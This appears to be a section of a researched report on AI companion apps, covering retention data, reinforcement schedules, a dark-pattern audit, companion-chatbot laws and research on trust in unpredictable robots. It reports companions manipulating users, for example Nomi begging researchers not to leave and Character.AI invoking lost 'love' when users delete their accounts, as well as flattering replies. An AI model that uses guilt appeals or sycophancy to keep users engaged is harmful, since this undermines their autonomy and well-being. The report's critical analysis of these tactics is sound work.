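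The characters also became better at following their instructions. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, such as by using the wrong tone or losing a personality trait, fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. In a broader evaluation of all 15 versions, the fall was smaller, from about 27% to 16%. Nie and colleagues argue that engagement and instruction-following don't have to conflict. Their results support that but don't show that consistency caused the extra engagement, because each version changed many things at once. Training for engagement also had side effects, and depth fell by 2.9% in one version where this training went too far.

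Meta also tested something close to a pleasant surprise. The ninth version could draw a picture when the user asked for one, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. The tenth could send a picture without being asked, which helped raise breadth by a further 2.1%. An unrequested picture doesn't change the persona, so it is surface variation. But the tenth version included other improvements, and users may have liked the pictures themselves more than their unpredictability.

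Tolan's developers reported a larger effect from a steadier persona in their companion app. OpenAI reports on its website that the app's next-day retention rose by more than 20% after it moved to GPT-5.1, and that the developers saw far less drift in its characters. This before-and-after comparison comes from two companies with a product to promote, and the new model probably improved more than consistency. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that a companion must keep changing to hold people's interest.

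### What Bside's players do

Most of the variety in Bside, a mobile game from the studio Kotoko AI, comes from events. Players write a character's personality, dress the character, read its posts and take it on adventures, which are branching stories in which it acts on the traits its player gave it. In *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed*, Zhu, who co-founded the studio, reports retention of about 60% on day 1 and 25% on day 7 in July 2026, based on the studio's internal data.

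In the same month, 41% of active players never opened the chat. Nearly 30% of players returned seven days after a day with an adventure, 5.4 percentage points more than after a day with a chat. The return rate was higher for adventures in all 24 of the daily groups that Zhu could follow for a full week. Zhu attributes this partly to players finding out who a character is "under pressure". If so, the appeal is close to what the fiction writers wanted from TombWriter, an unexpected action from a character whose nature is already known.

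Zhu acknowledges that these are correlations. Adventures are the game's deepest feature and attract committed players, who would probably have returned more often anyway. The same players can also appear in many of the 24 daily groups, so the repeated result is weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be. Zhu says a small group who only chat stay "strikingly" loyal, but publishes no figure. Players may also come back to protect a character they have spent weeks building, and the data can't separate this sense of ownership from the appeal of surprise.

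Bside's lead over other apps also comes mostly from the first day. Zhu compares it with the analytics company Adjust's general mobile benchmarks, which are about 26% retention on day 1 and 11–13% on day 7. Bside's day-7 retention is 42% of its day-1 retention, compared with 42–50% for the benchmarks. After the first day, Bside seems to lose players at about the normal rate or slightly faster. If surprising stories were what kept players, its lead should have widened during the week.

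### Are companion apps good at keeping users?

Benchmarks can't settle this, partly because they come from sources with very different methods:

| Products | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bside | about 60% | about 25% | not given | Its maker |
| Finch, a self-care app with a virtual pet | 54% | 37% | not given | An estimate quoted by Zhu |
| Mobile apps in general | 26% | 11–13% | not given | Adjust, quoted by Zhu |
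| AI companion apps | not given | 30–40% | 5–15% | A vendor's blog |
| Top consumer apps | not given | not given | over 30% | An investor's report |

The vendor's figures come from Kapex's *Retention Benchmarks for AI Companion Apps*, which attributes the day-30 range to published analyses but identifies no dataset. It says apps lose 60–70% of users by day 7, which would leave 30–40%. By that standard Bside would be below average, yet Zhu writes that most companion products struggle to match the 11–13% benchmark. Either the two accounts measure different things or at least one is wrong. The figure for top consumer apps comes from a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025), which gives it for comparison and does not describe how companion apps perform.

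Dating apps keep more of their users early on than companion apps do, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower reported by DatingNews. But Americans spent about 705 million hours on companion apps in the period the report covers for 2026, compared with 280 million on dating and social discovery apps. A companion app may lose most new users quickly while those who stay spend a lot of time on it.

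Data on paid subscriptions cover a longer period. RevenueCat, which provides subscription software, analysed 3,519 AI apps of many kinds, not companions specifically. After a year, the apps had kept an average of 6.1% of their monthly subscriptions, compared with 9.5% for apps without AI. RevenueCat suggests that novelty attracts subscribers and then wears off. That could encourage a company to keep supplying new surprises, or to build something that people value after the novelty has gone.

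Independent data on companion users are scarce. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Of these, 331 (75%) were still using chatbots and 108 had stopped using Character.AI. People who had quit may have been less willing to answer. Retention would be 28% if everyone who did not reply had stopped, and 91% if none of them had. The participants were also existing users, many of whom were already past the first weeks, when most people leave an app.

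In the survey, people who had made the chatbot a bigger part of their daily lives at the start were more likely to be using it a year later. Using it mainly for companionship made no clear difference, and neither did sharing personal information. Habit may therefore matter more for long-term retention than the depth of the relationship. The survey did not measure how surprising people found their companions.

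Zhang and colleagues also found that sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people. The study can't prove that the chatbots caused this, but the finding is a reason not to treat high retention as proof that a companion is good for its users.

### What would a decisive trial vary?

A small extension of the Blending experiment would help separate the effect of unpredictability from that of variety. One group would get the three models in a fixed rotation and another would get them in random order, so both would see the same mix of styles and abilities, and any difference in retention would come from the order. However, users might not notice whether the order was random, so a null result would be weak evidence about surprises that they can notice.

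A better trial would use visible events, such as a picture, a story or news from the character's day. Every user would receive the same number of events from the same pool. Half would know when to expect them, and the rest would receive them at unannounced times. Within each group, half the users would have a companion with fixed personality traits, and the other half would have one whose traits shifted gradually by a set amount. The model, its speed and its memory would be the same for everyone.

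If unannounced events raised retention only when the persona was fixed, companies would have a commercial reason to keep it stable. If the shifting persona retained more people, companies would instead have a reason to make the kind of change that is hardest to test in advance. The researchers should follow users for at least 90 days and record retention, well-being, complaints, and attempts to restore an earlier persona.

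Such a trial would need many users. If 10% of the control group returned on day 30, detecting a rise to 13% would take about 1,800 people per group, using the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a rise to 11% would take about 15,000 per group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week randomised trial by academics, but it began with only 183 people, of whom 155 finished. Study participants also have reasons to continue that ordinary customers do not. Companion makers can run large tests on their own customers. Chai shows each candidate model to 5,000 users within hours, and Meta typically gives each version in a test 10% of its traffic.

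## How do unpredictable rewards work, and what does the law forbid?

An unannounced gift might bring users back because they like it, or because they can't tell when the next one will come. Psychologists have studied the second effect since the 1930s, and it is strong in animals and gamblers. There is much less evidence for it in conversations with AI companions. Legislators have tried to ban unpredictable rewards anyway, but the laws they passed mostly restrict what a companion may say to children or why a company may give rewards, not unpredictability itself.

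### How schedules of reinforcement work

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes an animal or person more likely to repeat an action, and a schedule of reinforcement is the rule for which actions earn one. Carl Cheney recounts in a foreword to Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) that the psychologist B. F. Skinner came across the subject by accident. Skinner was running out of home-made food pellets one Saturday afternoon, so he stopped rewarding his rats for every press of a bar and let them earn at most one pellet a minute. He was surprised to find that the rats pressed more.

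In the 1950s Skinner and Charles Ferster tested 15 schedules at Harvard, mostly on pigeons. Their book draws on more than 70,000 hours of recordings and about a quarter of a billion responses. Skinner described the set-up in an article for American Scientist, *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957). A hungry pigeon pecks a plastic disc, and when the schedule allows, a tray of grain comes within reach for a few seconds. The basic schedules count either time or actions, and each can be fixed or variable:

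| Schedule | What earns the reward | Typical behaviour | Closest match in an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | The first action after a set time | A pause after each reward, then faster and faster responses | A bonus for the first visit of the day |
| Variable interval | The first action after a time that varies | A steady rate of response | Checking for messages that arrive at odd times |
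| Fixed ratio | Every nth action | A high rate, with a pause after each reward | A new level after a set number of points |
| Variable ratio | An action after a number that varies around an average | A very high rate for little reward | A random card draw |

Skinner called the variable-ratio schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems". He also found that animals kept responding for a long time after occasional rewards stopped. One pigeon had been getting food on every 900th peck. After the researchers disconnected the food tray, it pecked 73,000 times in four and a half hours. Because that pigeon was on a fixed ratio, its persistence shows that rewards don't have to be random to keep a behaviour going, and it may be enough that they are rare.

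### A worked example

Suppose each message to a companion has a 20% chance of bringing a reward, such as a rare picture, whatever happened before. If p is the chance of a reward, then

P(no reward in n messages) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of getting no reward in ten messages is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The average wait for a reward is 1/p, or five messages. After ten messages without a reward, the average remaining wait is still five, because the program keeps no record of the failures and the next message has the same 20% chance of a reward.

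Strictly speaking, this is a random-ratio schedule, which is what slot machines use. *Random-ratio schedules of reinforcement* (Haw, 2008) distinguishes it from the classic variable-ratio schedule, in which the experimenter draws the number of actions required for each reward from a short list. On the classic schedule, the next action becomes more likely to be rewarded after each failure, so a long losing run does mean that a win is near. The three schedules below all give one reward per five messages on average. The classic variable-ratio example uses every length from one to nine equally often.

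| Chance that the next message brings a reward | Just after a reward | After four failures | After eight failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | 0% | 100% | cannot happen |
| Classic variable ratio | 11% | 20% | 100% |
| Random ratio | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On the fixed ratio, a user who has just had a reward knows that the next four messages will bring nothing, so this is a natural time to stop. Skinner's pigeons paused at the same point. The random ratio has no such point. If a reward is worth v to the user and each message takes effort c, another message is worthwhile as long as pv is greater than c. Neither a win nor a losing run changes p, so the user stops only when tired, when the reward loses its appeal, or when something else comes up.

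It is less clear how much this mathematical difference affects people. Haw found only one published study that compared human players on the two schedules. The 20 students in it gambled with pretend money and showed no difference in behaviour, but the study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Haw suspects that players respond more to early wins and long losing runs than to the average rate of winning. Random rewards produce plenty of both. In the 20% example, about half of all rewards arrive within three messages, while one wait in nine lasts longer than ten messages.

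Users also rarely know the odds. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the pictures still arrive at the 20% rate and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company has switched them off. After ten messages without a picture, the probability that the feature still works is

0.9 × 0.107 / (0.9 × 0.107 + 0.1) ≈ 49%

so the user still can't tell. If every message had brought a picture, the first one without would have settled the matter. Unpredictable rewards therefore make it harder for users to notice that a companion has changed, and this would be a problem for oversight even if nobody used the companion compulsively.

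### Does this carry over to conversation?

In *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, Shen and Yoon (2025) identify four features of chatbots that might encourage addiction: varying replies, text that appears immediately and word by word, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable replies. They reason that slight variation between replies makes the user's reward uncertain, which tends to increase the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards. They compare the word-by-word display to the graphics of a slot machine, which signal that a result is coming.

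This is a theoretical argument, and conversation differs from a pigeon's box in ways that weaken it. A peck either brings grain or does not, whereas most replies from a companion are worth something to the user. If nearly every reply is pleasant, the user is rewarded nearly every time, in varying forms. Users can also influence the result, since a more interesting message will probably get a more interesting answer, whereas a pigeon cannot improve its chances by pecking more carefully.

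The button that asks for a different reply to the same message is the part of a chat app most like a slot machine, because each press takes almost no effort and produces a new random reply. In Chai's reward-model experiment, users asked for fewer new replies, and more of them returned. This gamble can't have been the main attraction, or retention should have fallen. The experiment doesn't rule out some effect, though, because better replies could explain both changes.

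Users' accounts also point to other features. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. Of these, 125 were mainly about escaping into role-play, 86 about attachment to a companion and 13 about endlessly searching for information. The "genie" in the title refers to the idea that users can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort, which is nearly the opposite of an uncertain reward.

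Agreeableness (13 cases) and emotional manipulation through human-like cues (11) stood out among the design features in the companion cases. For example, Character.AI warned people that they would lose "the love that we shared" if they deleted their account. Role-players mentioned customisation (22 cases) and being able to run many chats at once (6). Shen and colleagues link their findings on agreeable replies and instant feedback to the earlier list of four patterns, but they don't link varying replies to it. One person did blame "the variety of new responses", but was talking about AI search rather than a companion.

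The absence of varying replies from this list is only weak evidence against the theory, because people may not know what keeps them using a product. A gambler could blame boredom or debt without mentioning the unpredictable rewards. How role-players cut down is a little more informative. They described substitutes such as writing, drawing, gaming or other hobbies as helpful in 18 of the 19 accounts that mentioned them. Perhaps these users mainly wanted stories, although many games also contain random rewards.

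Critics also question whether chatbot addiction exists as a condition. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, which found insufficient evidence that people suffer negative consequences or become less able to function. Shen and colleagues respond that, of the 197 entries in their data that reported any symptom, 63 described conflict with other parts of life and 45 described failed attempts to cut down. These accounts show that some people feel seriously harmed, but they can't show how common this is, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction and no clinician assessed the people who wrote them.

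Even a confirmed variable-ratio effect would not prove harm. In a passage from Chapter 4 of *About Behaviorism*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner observed that the same schedule affects people who explore, invent, do research or make art, and that we usually call their persistence dedication. Whether continuing to talk to a companion is bad for someone depends on what they gain and what they give up.

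### What an audit of five apps found

The design of the apps is easier to document than its effect on users. Researchers often study that design in terms of dark patterns, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's report *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) defines as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. The report identifies risks in both the underlying models and the interfaces that companies build around them.

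In their scripted test, Rauh and colleagues looked mainly at interfaces. From a list of more than 130 companion apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focused on simulated relationships and offered enough customisation. One researcher went through each app on a freshly reset phone in three stages: signing up, using it without paying, and using it with a subscription. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 and then 25 hours to see how it tried to win the user back. Two people independently annotated each recording from the second and third stages, then compared notes.

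They recorded 276 instances of dark patterns:

| App | Unclear, missing or false information | Skewed or restricted choices | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |

Most of these did not involve randomness. The most common type, with 53 instances, was a lopsided choice, such as a large button to subscribe and a tiny "X" to decline. Many others concealed what a feature cost. The totals don't measure harm, since a small "X" counts as much as a false promise. Annotators sometimes disagreed about what counted as ordinary marketing, especially with rewards for inviting friends and features that unlock at a certain level.

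Linky had the clearest variable-ratio rewards. Its users can spend in-app currency to draw random cards of varying rarity, a format called "gacha" after Japanese toy vending machines. Its game centre also includes slot-machine games. The annotators could not agree on whether the lack of a warning about the card draws was itself a dark pattern.

Most rewards in the audit were more predictable. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for opening the app each day, which is close to a fixed-interval schedule. Linky put this daily reward on its subscription page so users would keep seeing the subscription offer when they collected it. The relationship levels in the same three apps should work like a fixed-ratio schedule, but only if users know the rules. Paradot sometimes raised a user's level without explanation, which can feel random even if the software follows a fixed rule.

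Notifications fall somewhere in between. Linky sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and the user had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Someone who checks the phone and occasionally finds a welcome message is on something like a variable-interval schedule. But with dozens of messages a day, one is nearly always waiting, so their number and content probably matter more than their timing.

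Nomi had no games, levels or shop, yet its total was close to the others'. When the researchers told their Nomi companion they would unsubscribe and delete the app, it begged them not to leave. A company can therefore pressure users without using random rewards. Rauh and colleagues did not test how any of these features affected people, and their results describe the apps as they were in November 2025.

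### Random rewards and varied personalities

Random rewards come from variation in how much the user values the replies, not from variation in the replies themselves. The companion with four harmless greetings had an entropy of 2 bits, but its rewards weren't random because each greeting was equally good for the user. A companion that replies "I'm so glad you're here" 20% of the time and "OK" the rest of the time has an entropy of only about 0.7 bits, yet it gives rewards on the same schedule as the rare picture in the earlier example.

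The same test applies to moods. If a companion is cheerful on some days and thoughtful on others but always attentive, its moods are surface variation, and the user doesn't gain or lose anything from them. If it is usually cold but becomes affectionate after an unpredictable number of messages, affection is the reward. The software might produce both patterns in the same way, by varying a hidden value, so a regulator would have to look at what the companion withholds and whether users get it by sending more messages.

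Gradual change in a persona doesn't fit any of the four schedules, because no particular action earns it. It can still become a reward if the company sells growth in small, unpredictable steps, for instance by revealing a new piece of backstory after a random number of chats.

### California's abandoned ban

California came close to banning unpredictable rewards in companion chatbots. Early versions of the state's companion chatbot bill, shown on CalMatters' page for *SB 243* (2025), required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards at "unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". These are the variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. The clause at first protected only minors, but legislators later extended it to all users.

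The clause applied regardless of purpose or harm. A companion that sent a poem on random days would have violated it if a poem counts as a reward, even if its maker only wanted it to be charming. The same sentence required operators to prevent chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which could describe almost any improvement that users like.

Legislators also differed from the psychologists over what counts as a reward. In a July 2025 analysis, *SB 243*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the clause as also covering "emotional cues", such as an unsolicited "I miss you" to someone who has stopped using the app. Such a message may work through guilt rather than uncertainty, and it would put the same pressure on a lonely user if it came at eight every evening.

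A later amendment removed the whole clause, and the documents contain no explanation. Trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, but the objections the committee recorded were about its definitions, notices, audits and private lawsuits, not the ban on unpredictable rewards. The same amendment removed a requirement for regular independent third-party audits. This may have weakened oversight more than removing the clause did, because auditors could have examined how often a companion did certain things, which users can't measure themselves.

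The version that became law in October 2025 does not restrict variation. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take measures against sexual content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Starting in July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

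### Oregon's test of purpose

The Oregon Legislative Assembly revived the idea in a narrower form in *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which passed in March. Its rule on rewards applies only when an operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor. The operator must then take reasonable measures to stop the companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise the user's time with it. The rule applies whether the rewards come "on a variable schedule or otherwise".

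Because of those last two words, the rule applies regardless of the reward schedule. It covers a fixed daily bonus meant to keep a child in the app, but not a random gift given for some other purpose. The word "affirmations" extends the rule to praise. This fits the Reddit accounts better than a rule about randomness would, since people with companions complained about agreeableness, among other features.

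An outsider can count gifts and estimate how random they are, but needs internal documents to find out why a company gives them. If those documents showed that the company had compared two reward schemes and kept the one that lengthened children's sessions, a court could reasonably infer the purpose. The rule would be harder to apply to a model trained to predict whether users will continue a conversation, as one version of Chai's reward model was. The training is meant to prolong use, but nobody designed a particular system of rewards, and a court would have to decide whether warm replies that emerged from training amount to one.

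With minors, the act also forbids a companion to simulate romantic interest or emotional dependence, claim to be human, or respond to a goodbye with unsolicited distress intended to arouse guilt. Nomi's plea to the researchers is a message of this last kind. For adults, the act requires only a notice that the companion is artificial, if someone might think otherwise, and a protocol for handling suicide and self-harm.

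The California and Oregon definitions also exclude video game characters that can discuss only the game, so a creature-raising game with random prizes may escape both acts if its creature can discuss only the game. Oregon's definition covers only companions that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustain a personal dialogue. Read literally, it excludes a companion that never asks such questions.

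### New York, Washington and China

New York's legislature has passed two measures on AI companions. The first, passed with the state budget in May 2025, requires companies to disclose that a companion isn't human and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, as WSKG (2025) reported. The second, bill S9051B, is much stricter but covers only minors. The Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June 2026, a few days after the Senate, and it then went to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

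The New York State Senate bill prohibits companions from using features that it classes as unsafe for minors. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, a companion may not, among other things, suggest that it is human, imply that it has a relationship with the user, present output as its own opinions or emotional appeals, or flatter the user. These rules apply to what the companion says, regardless of how predictable the companion is. They also prohibit much of what makes a persona convincing, so a companion that complied fully would barely function as one for users under 18.

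Washington's House Bill 2225, also from 2026, requires operators to protect minors from manipulative engagement techniques, such as excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use. Like Oregon's rule, it depends on a technique's purpose. A random gift would be a problem if it served to deepen or prolong a child's emotional relationship with the companion, and its timing would matter only as evidence of that purpose.

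The December 2025 draft of China's measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, had no such age limit on its main design rule. The draft barred providers from designing services with the aim of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. A company would have broken that rule by rationing affection to keep people talking, but not by simply giving its characters moods.

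On the day the Chinese rules arrived, some platforms deleted user-created companions, a far more drastic change for users than any shift in a companion's mood. A law against manipulation can therefore make companions less reliable for existing users, unless it gives companies time and a reason to preserve what those users have built.

### Three companions under these laws

Three hypothetical AI companions show where the laws differ. The first has a hidden mood value that makes it cheerful or withdrawn. The second has traits that shift slowly as it remembers more about the user. The third has a steady persona but attaches a small gift to a random 20% of its replies.

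| Law | Moody companion | Evolving companion | Random gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, abandoned clause | Covered if warmth counts as a reward | Covered only if the change encourages more use | Covered |
| California, as enacted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Oregon, minors only | Covered if it rations warmth to prolong use, or acts hurt when the user leaves | Allowed, if it simulates no romance or dependence | Covered if the purpose is to reinforce behaviour or prolong use |
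| New York (S9051B), minors only | Covered if it expresses its moods as emotional appeals | Covered if it implies a relationship or has opinions of its own | Not covered by the rules on speech listed above |

All three companions are legal for adults under the California and Oregon acts. Neither act treats a changing persona as a fault in itself. Both define a companion partly by its ability to sustain a relationship over time, and Oregon's definition specifically mentions remembering past conversations to personalise later ones. Neither act requires an operator to test a companion again after an update or to warn users that its character will change, so these laws hardly address the kind of unpredictability that users have protested against most.

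European law may prohibit more. The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in some circumstances, and Rauh and colleagues ask whether dark patterns in companion apps could fall under this ban. They want regulators to classify AI services with significant potential for forming relationships as high-risk, which would require human oversight and assessments before sale. They also found that the terms of Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky let the companies change them immediately and without notice. They think existing consumer and data protection law could address many of these practices.

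### Objections to the laws

Business groups mostly argue that the laws cover too much. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of New York's second bill, argues that the bill's broad definitions would cover educational and research tools and effectively keep minors from technology they need. In California, TechNet and its allies asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is "meeting a user's social needs". The committee's analysis replied that such a tool would not normally amount to a core social relationship. It also defended including general-purpose chatbots, because people form intense attachments to them too.

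That reply is convincing about attachment but less so about unpredictable rewards, because a general-purpose chatbot varies its answers for reasons unrelated to companionship. Under California's abandoned clause, a court might have had to decide whether an unusually good answer was a reward. Oregon's test of purpose largely avoids this problem.

A second difficulty is that companies can't treat minors differently without some idea of which users are minors. Both TechNet and the Business Council objected to the burden of checking ages. The California committee answered that the bill, as it then stood, only required a general warning that companions might not suit some minors. That answer doesn't work for laws that restrict features only for minors. Under Oregon's "has reason to believe" wording, companies don't have to check everyone, but they also have a reason not to look too closely.

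TechNet's coalition also warned that private lawsuits would punish trivial faults, such as a glitch that stops a three-hour reminder from appearing. At $1,000 per violation, a glitch affecting 10,000 children could in theory cost $10 million. But California and Oregon require plaintiffs to have suffered an actual injury or loss, so most of those children would have no claim. The same requirement makes it difficult to sue over random rewards. A child who paid for card draws could show a financial loss, but one who only stayed on too many evenings hoping for a kind message would have to persuade a court that this was an injury and that the rewards had caused it.

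## Do people trust a robot they cannot predict?

Lawmakers have paid little attention to machines that are merely hard to predict, but psychologists and engineers have studied them for decades, mostly using robots, with mixed results. People tend to trust a robot less when it performs badly, but they sometimes like an unpredictable robot more than a predictable one, and they often treat it as if it had a mind. Many of the experiments are small, and several made a robot unpredictable by making it go wrong, so it is hard to tell whether people reacted to the unpredictability or to the errors.

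### What it means to trust a machine

*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) quotes a widely used definition by Lee and See, in which trust is an attitude of expecting an agent to help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. By this definition, someone who knew exactly what a machine would do next would have little need to trust it.

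In 1994 Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in automation begins with predictability. In her account, people first judge whether a machine behaves consistently, then whether they can depend on it, and finally whether to have faith in it in situations they haven't yet seen. Lee and See also treat predictability as part of a machine's performance, along with its reliability and ability.

Models of trust between people give predictability a smaller role. Christoforakos and colleagues describe one by Mayer and colleagues, in which trustworthiness depends on ability, good intentions and integrity. A witty friend can have all three even if nobody can guess their next joke. By the same standard, a companion could be trustworthy even if its outcomes are hard to predict, as long as it keeps to its limits.

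Trust is warranted when a person's expectations match the machine's reliability. People who trust a robot too much may ignore it for long periods and then struggle to work out what is happening when it needs help. People who trust it too little may not use it at all. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of SWORD, an armed robot system that arrived in Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Their distrust may well have been justified. By contrast, one bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it Purple Hearts for its excellent work.

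### What the meta-analyses found

Hancock and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, on trust in robots. They found 29 papers from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable comparisons between groups. They sorted the influences on trust into those from the robot, the person and the environment, and divided the robot's influence into performance (such as reliability and false alarms) and attributes (such as personality and human-likeness).

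| Influence on trust | Correlation (r) | Difference between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All influences together | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Robot | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| – its performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| – its attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The second measure, d, is the difference between two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation, which is how much individuals typically vary. If trust follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.71 means that a random person from the more trusting group will trust the robot more than a random person from the other group does about 69% of the time. A correlation of 0.26 is more modest. Its square is 0.07, so the influences account for about 7% of the variation in trust.

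Hancock and colleagues concluded that the robot's performance mattered most for trust, followed by its attributes. The evidence on performance is consistent across both columns, although the experimental figure comes from only two studies with 554 people in total. The evidence on attributes is less consistent, because they made a clear difference in eight experiments but had almost no correlation with trust. It would be risky to conclude from this that a charming personality can make up for poor performance.

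Neither performance figure measures the effect of unpredictability. Hancock and colleagues used "predictability" as a search term, but the performance measures they list as examples are reliability, false alarm rate and failure rate. A robot that fails on every tenth task and one that fails at random 10% of the time have the same failure rate, but users can prepare for the next failure only with the first. The studies also measured trust almost exclusively by asking people once, after a single interaction, and what people say about trusting a robot doesn't always match what they do.

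A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, confirmed that all three groups of influences matter, including people's own characteristics, for which the first analysis had found little evidence. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the question of predictability. It sorted studies by what made the user vulnerable, and suggested that researchers focus on improving performance in situations where people are unsure how reliable the robot will be. But its model comparing the types of vulnerability was not statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that this uncertainty matters more than other risks.

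### Why people see a mind in what they can't predict

Trust doesn't depend only on performance. Unpredictability also encourages anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that isn't human, and this can lead people to warm to an erratic machine. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) attributes this tendency to people's desire to understand, predict and control what is around them, which psychologists call effectance motivation. When a machine frustrates that desire, people look for a cause, and the cause they know best is a mind like their own. They ask what the machine wants and use the answer to guess what it will do next.

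Epley, one of the psychologists behind this theory, gives a car as an example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. Drivers give no further thought to a car that starts, but they may get angry at one that won't, as if it had refused.

Waytz summarises several tests of the theory. In one, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer had a mind. This was only a correlation, and people who think of a computer as a person might also notice its faults more. In each of three experiments, people attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that worked unpredictably than to ones that worked predictably. Thinking about the unpredictable ones also produced more activity in brain regions that people use to think about other minds.

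A further experiment is the best evidence that people anthropomorphise a robot because they want to predict it. All the participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid some of them, chosen at random, for predicting what it would do. The paid participants anthropomorphised the robot more. Payment made prediction more important to them without making the robot's behaviour any stranger, so strangeness alone can't explain the difference.

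The theory also implies that seeing a mind should make people feel more in control. Waytz and colleagues tested this by showing people short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. Participants described two in human terms and two objectively, and felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* similarly suggests that unpredictability may lead people to see a mind, and that seeing a mind may make the behaviour seem more predictable.

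People may feel they can predict something when they can't. Waytz points out that nobody has shown whether people who treat a chess computer as a person are more likely to beat it, and that their sense of mastery may be an illusion. If it is, someone who says "I know what she's like" about a companion may be no better than a stranger at predicting when it will break its limits.

Not every test has supported the theory that unpredictability makes a robot seem more autonomous. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019) had people and a robot move their heads either in step or out of step with each other. If the theory is right, people should have seen more of a mind in the robot when it moved out of step. Among the 53 people analysed, the type of movement made no consistent difference to their questionnaire answers, how much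 money they gave the robot in a sharing game, or their performance on a reaction-time task.

People who saw the robot as more human gave it more money, so the measures probably captured something real. One explanation is that the random head movements mattered too little for people to wonder why they happened. People had no reason to predict them, whereas they do have a reason to predict a car that won't start or a robot whose behavior they are paid to predict. If so, unpredictability makes something seem to have a mind mainly when people have a reason to care what it does next.

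### Robots that contradict themselves and cheat

Waytz also describes an experiment by Eyssel and colleagues (2011) that fits this explanation. Some participants expected to meet a robot and learned that its behaviour was either predictable or unpredictable, while others didn't expect to meet it. Those expecting to meet the unpredictable robot saw it as more human and accepted it more readily than the other groups did. But they hadn't met the robot yet, and an unpredictable robot may be more appealing before its unpredictability causes problems.

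In another experiment, 62 people at Bielefeld University in Germany each unpacked nine kitchen items for an imaginary friend while a humanoid robot made by Honda told them where everything went. With one group the robot only spoke, and with a second it also made matching gestures. With a third group, its spoken instructions were still always correct, but 11 of its 21 gestures contradicted them, so it might point down while saying "put it up there".

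| Average result | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly contradictory gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness and enjoyment | 3.23 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| Would like to live with the robot | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Rating of own performance | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.05 |
| Items not put in the right place | 2.8% | 2.7% | 11.1% |

People made about four times as many mistakes with the contradictory robot, roughly one each. They noticed that they had done worse, yet they were keener to live with this robot than the other groups were with theirs. Several later told the experimenter that it was "cheeky" or had tried to fool them, which is the kind of explanation the sense-making theory predicts.

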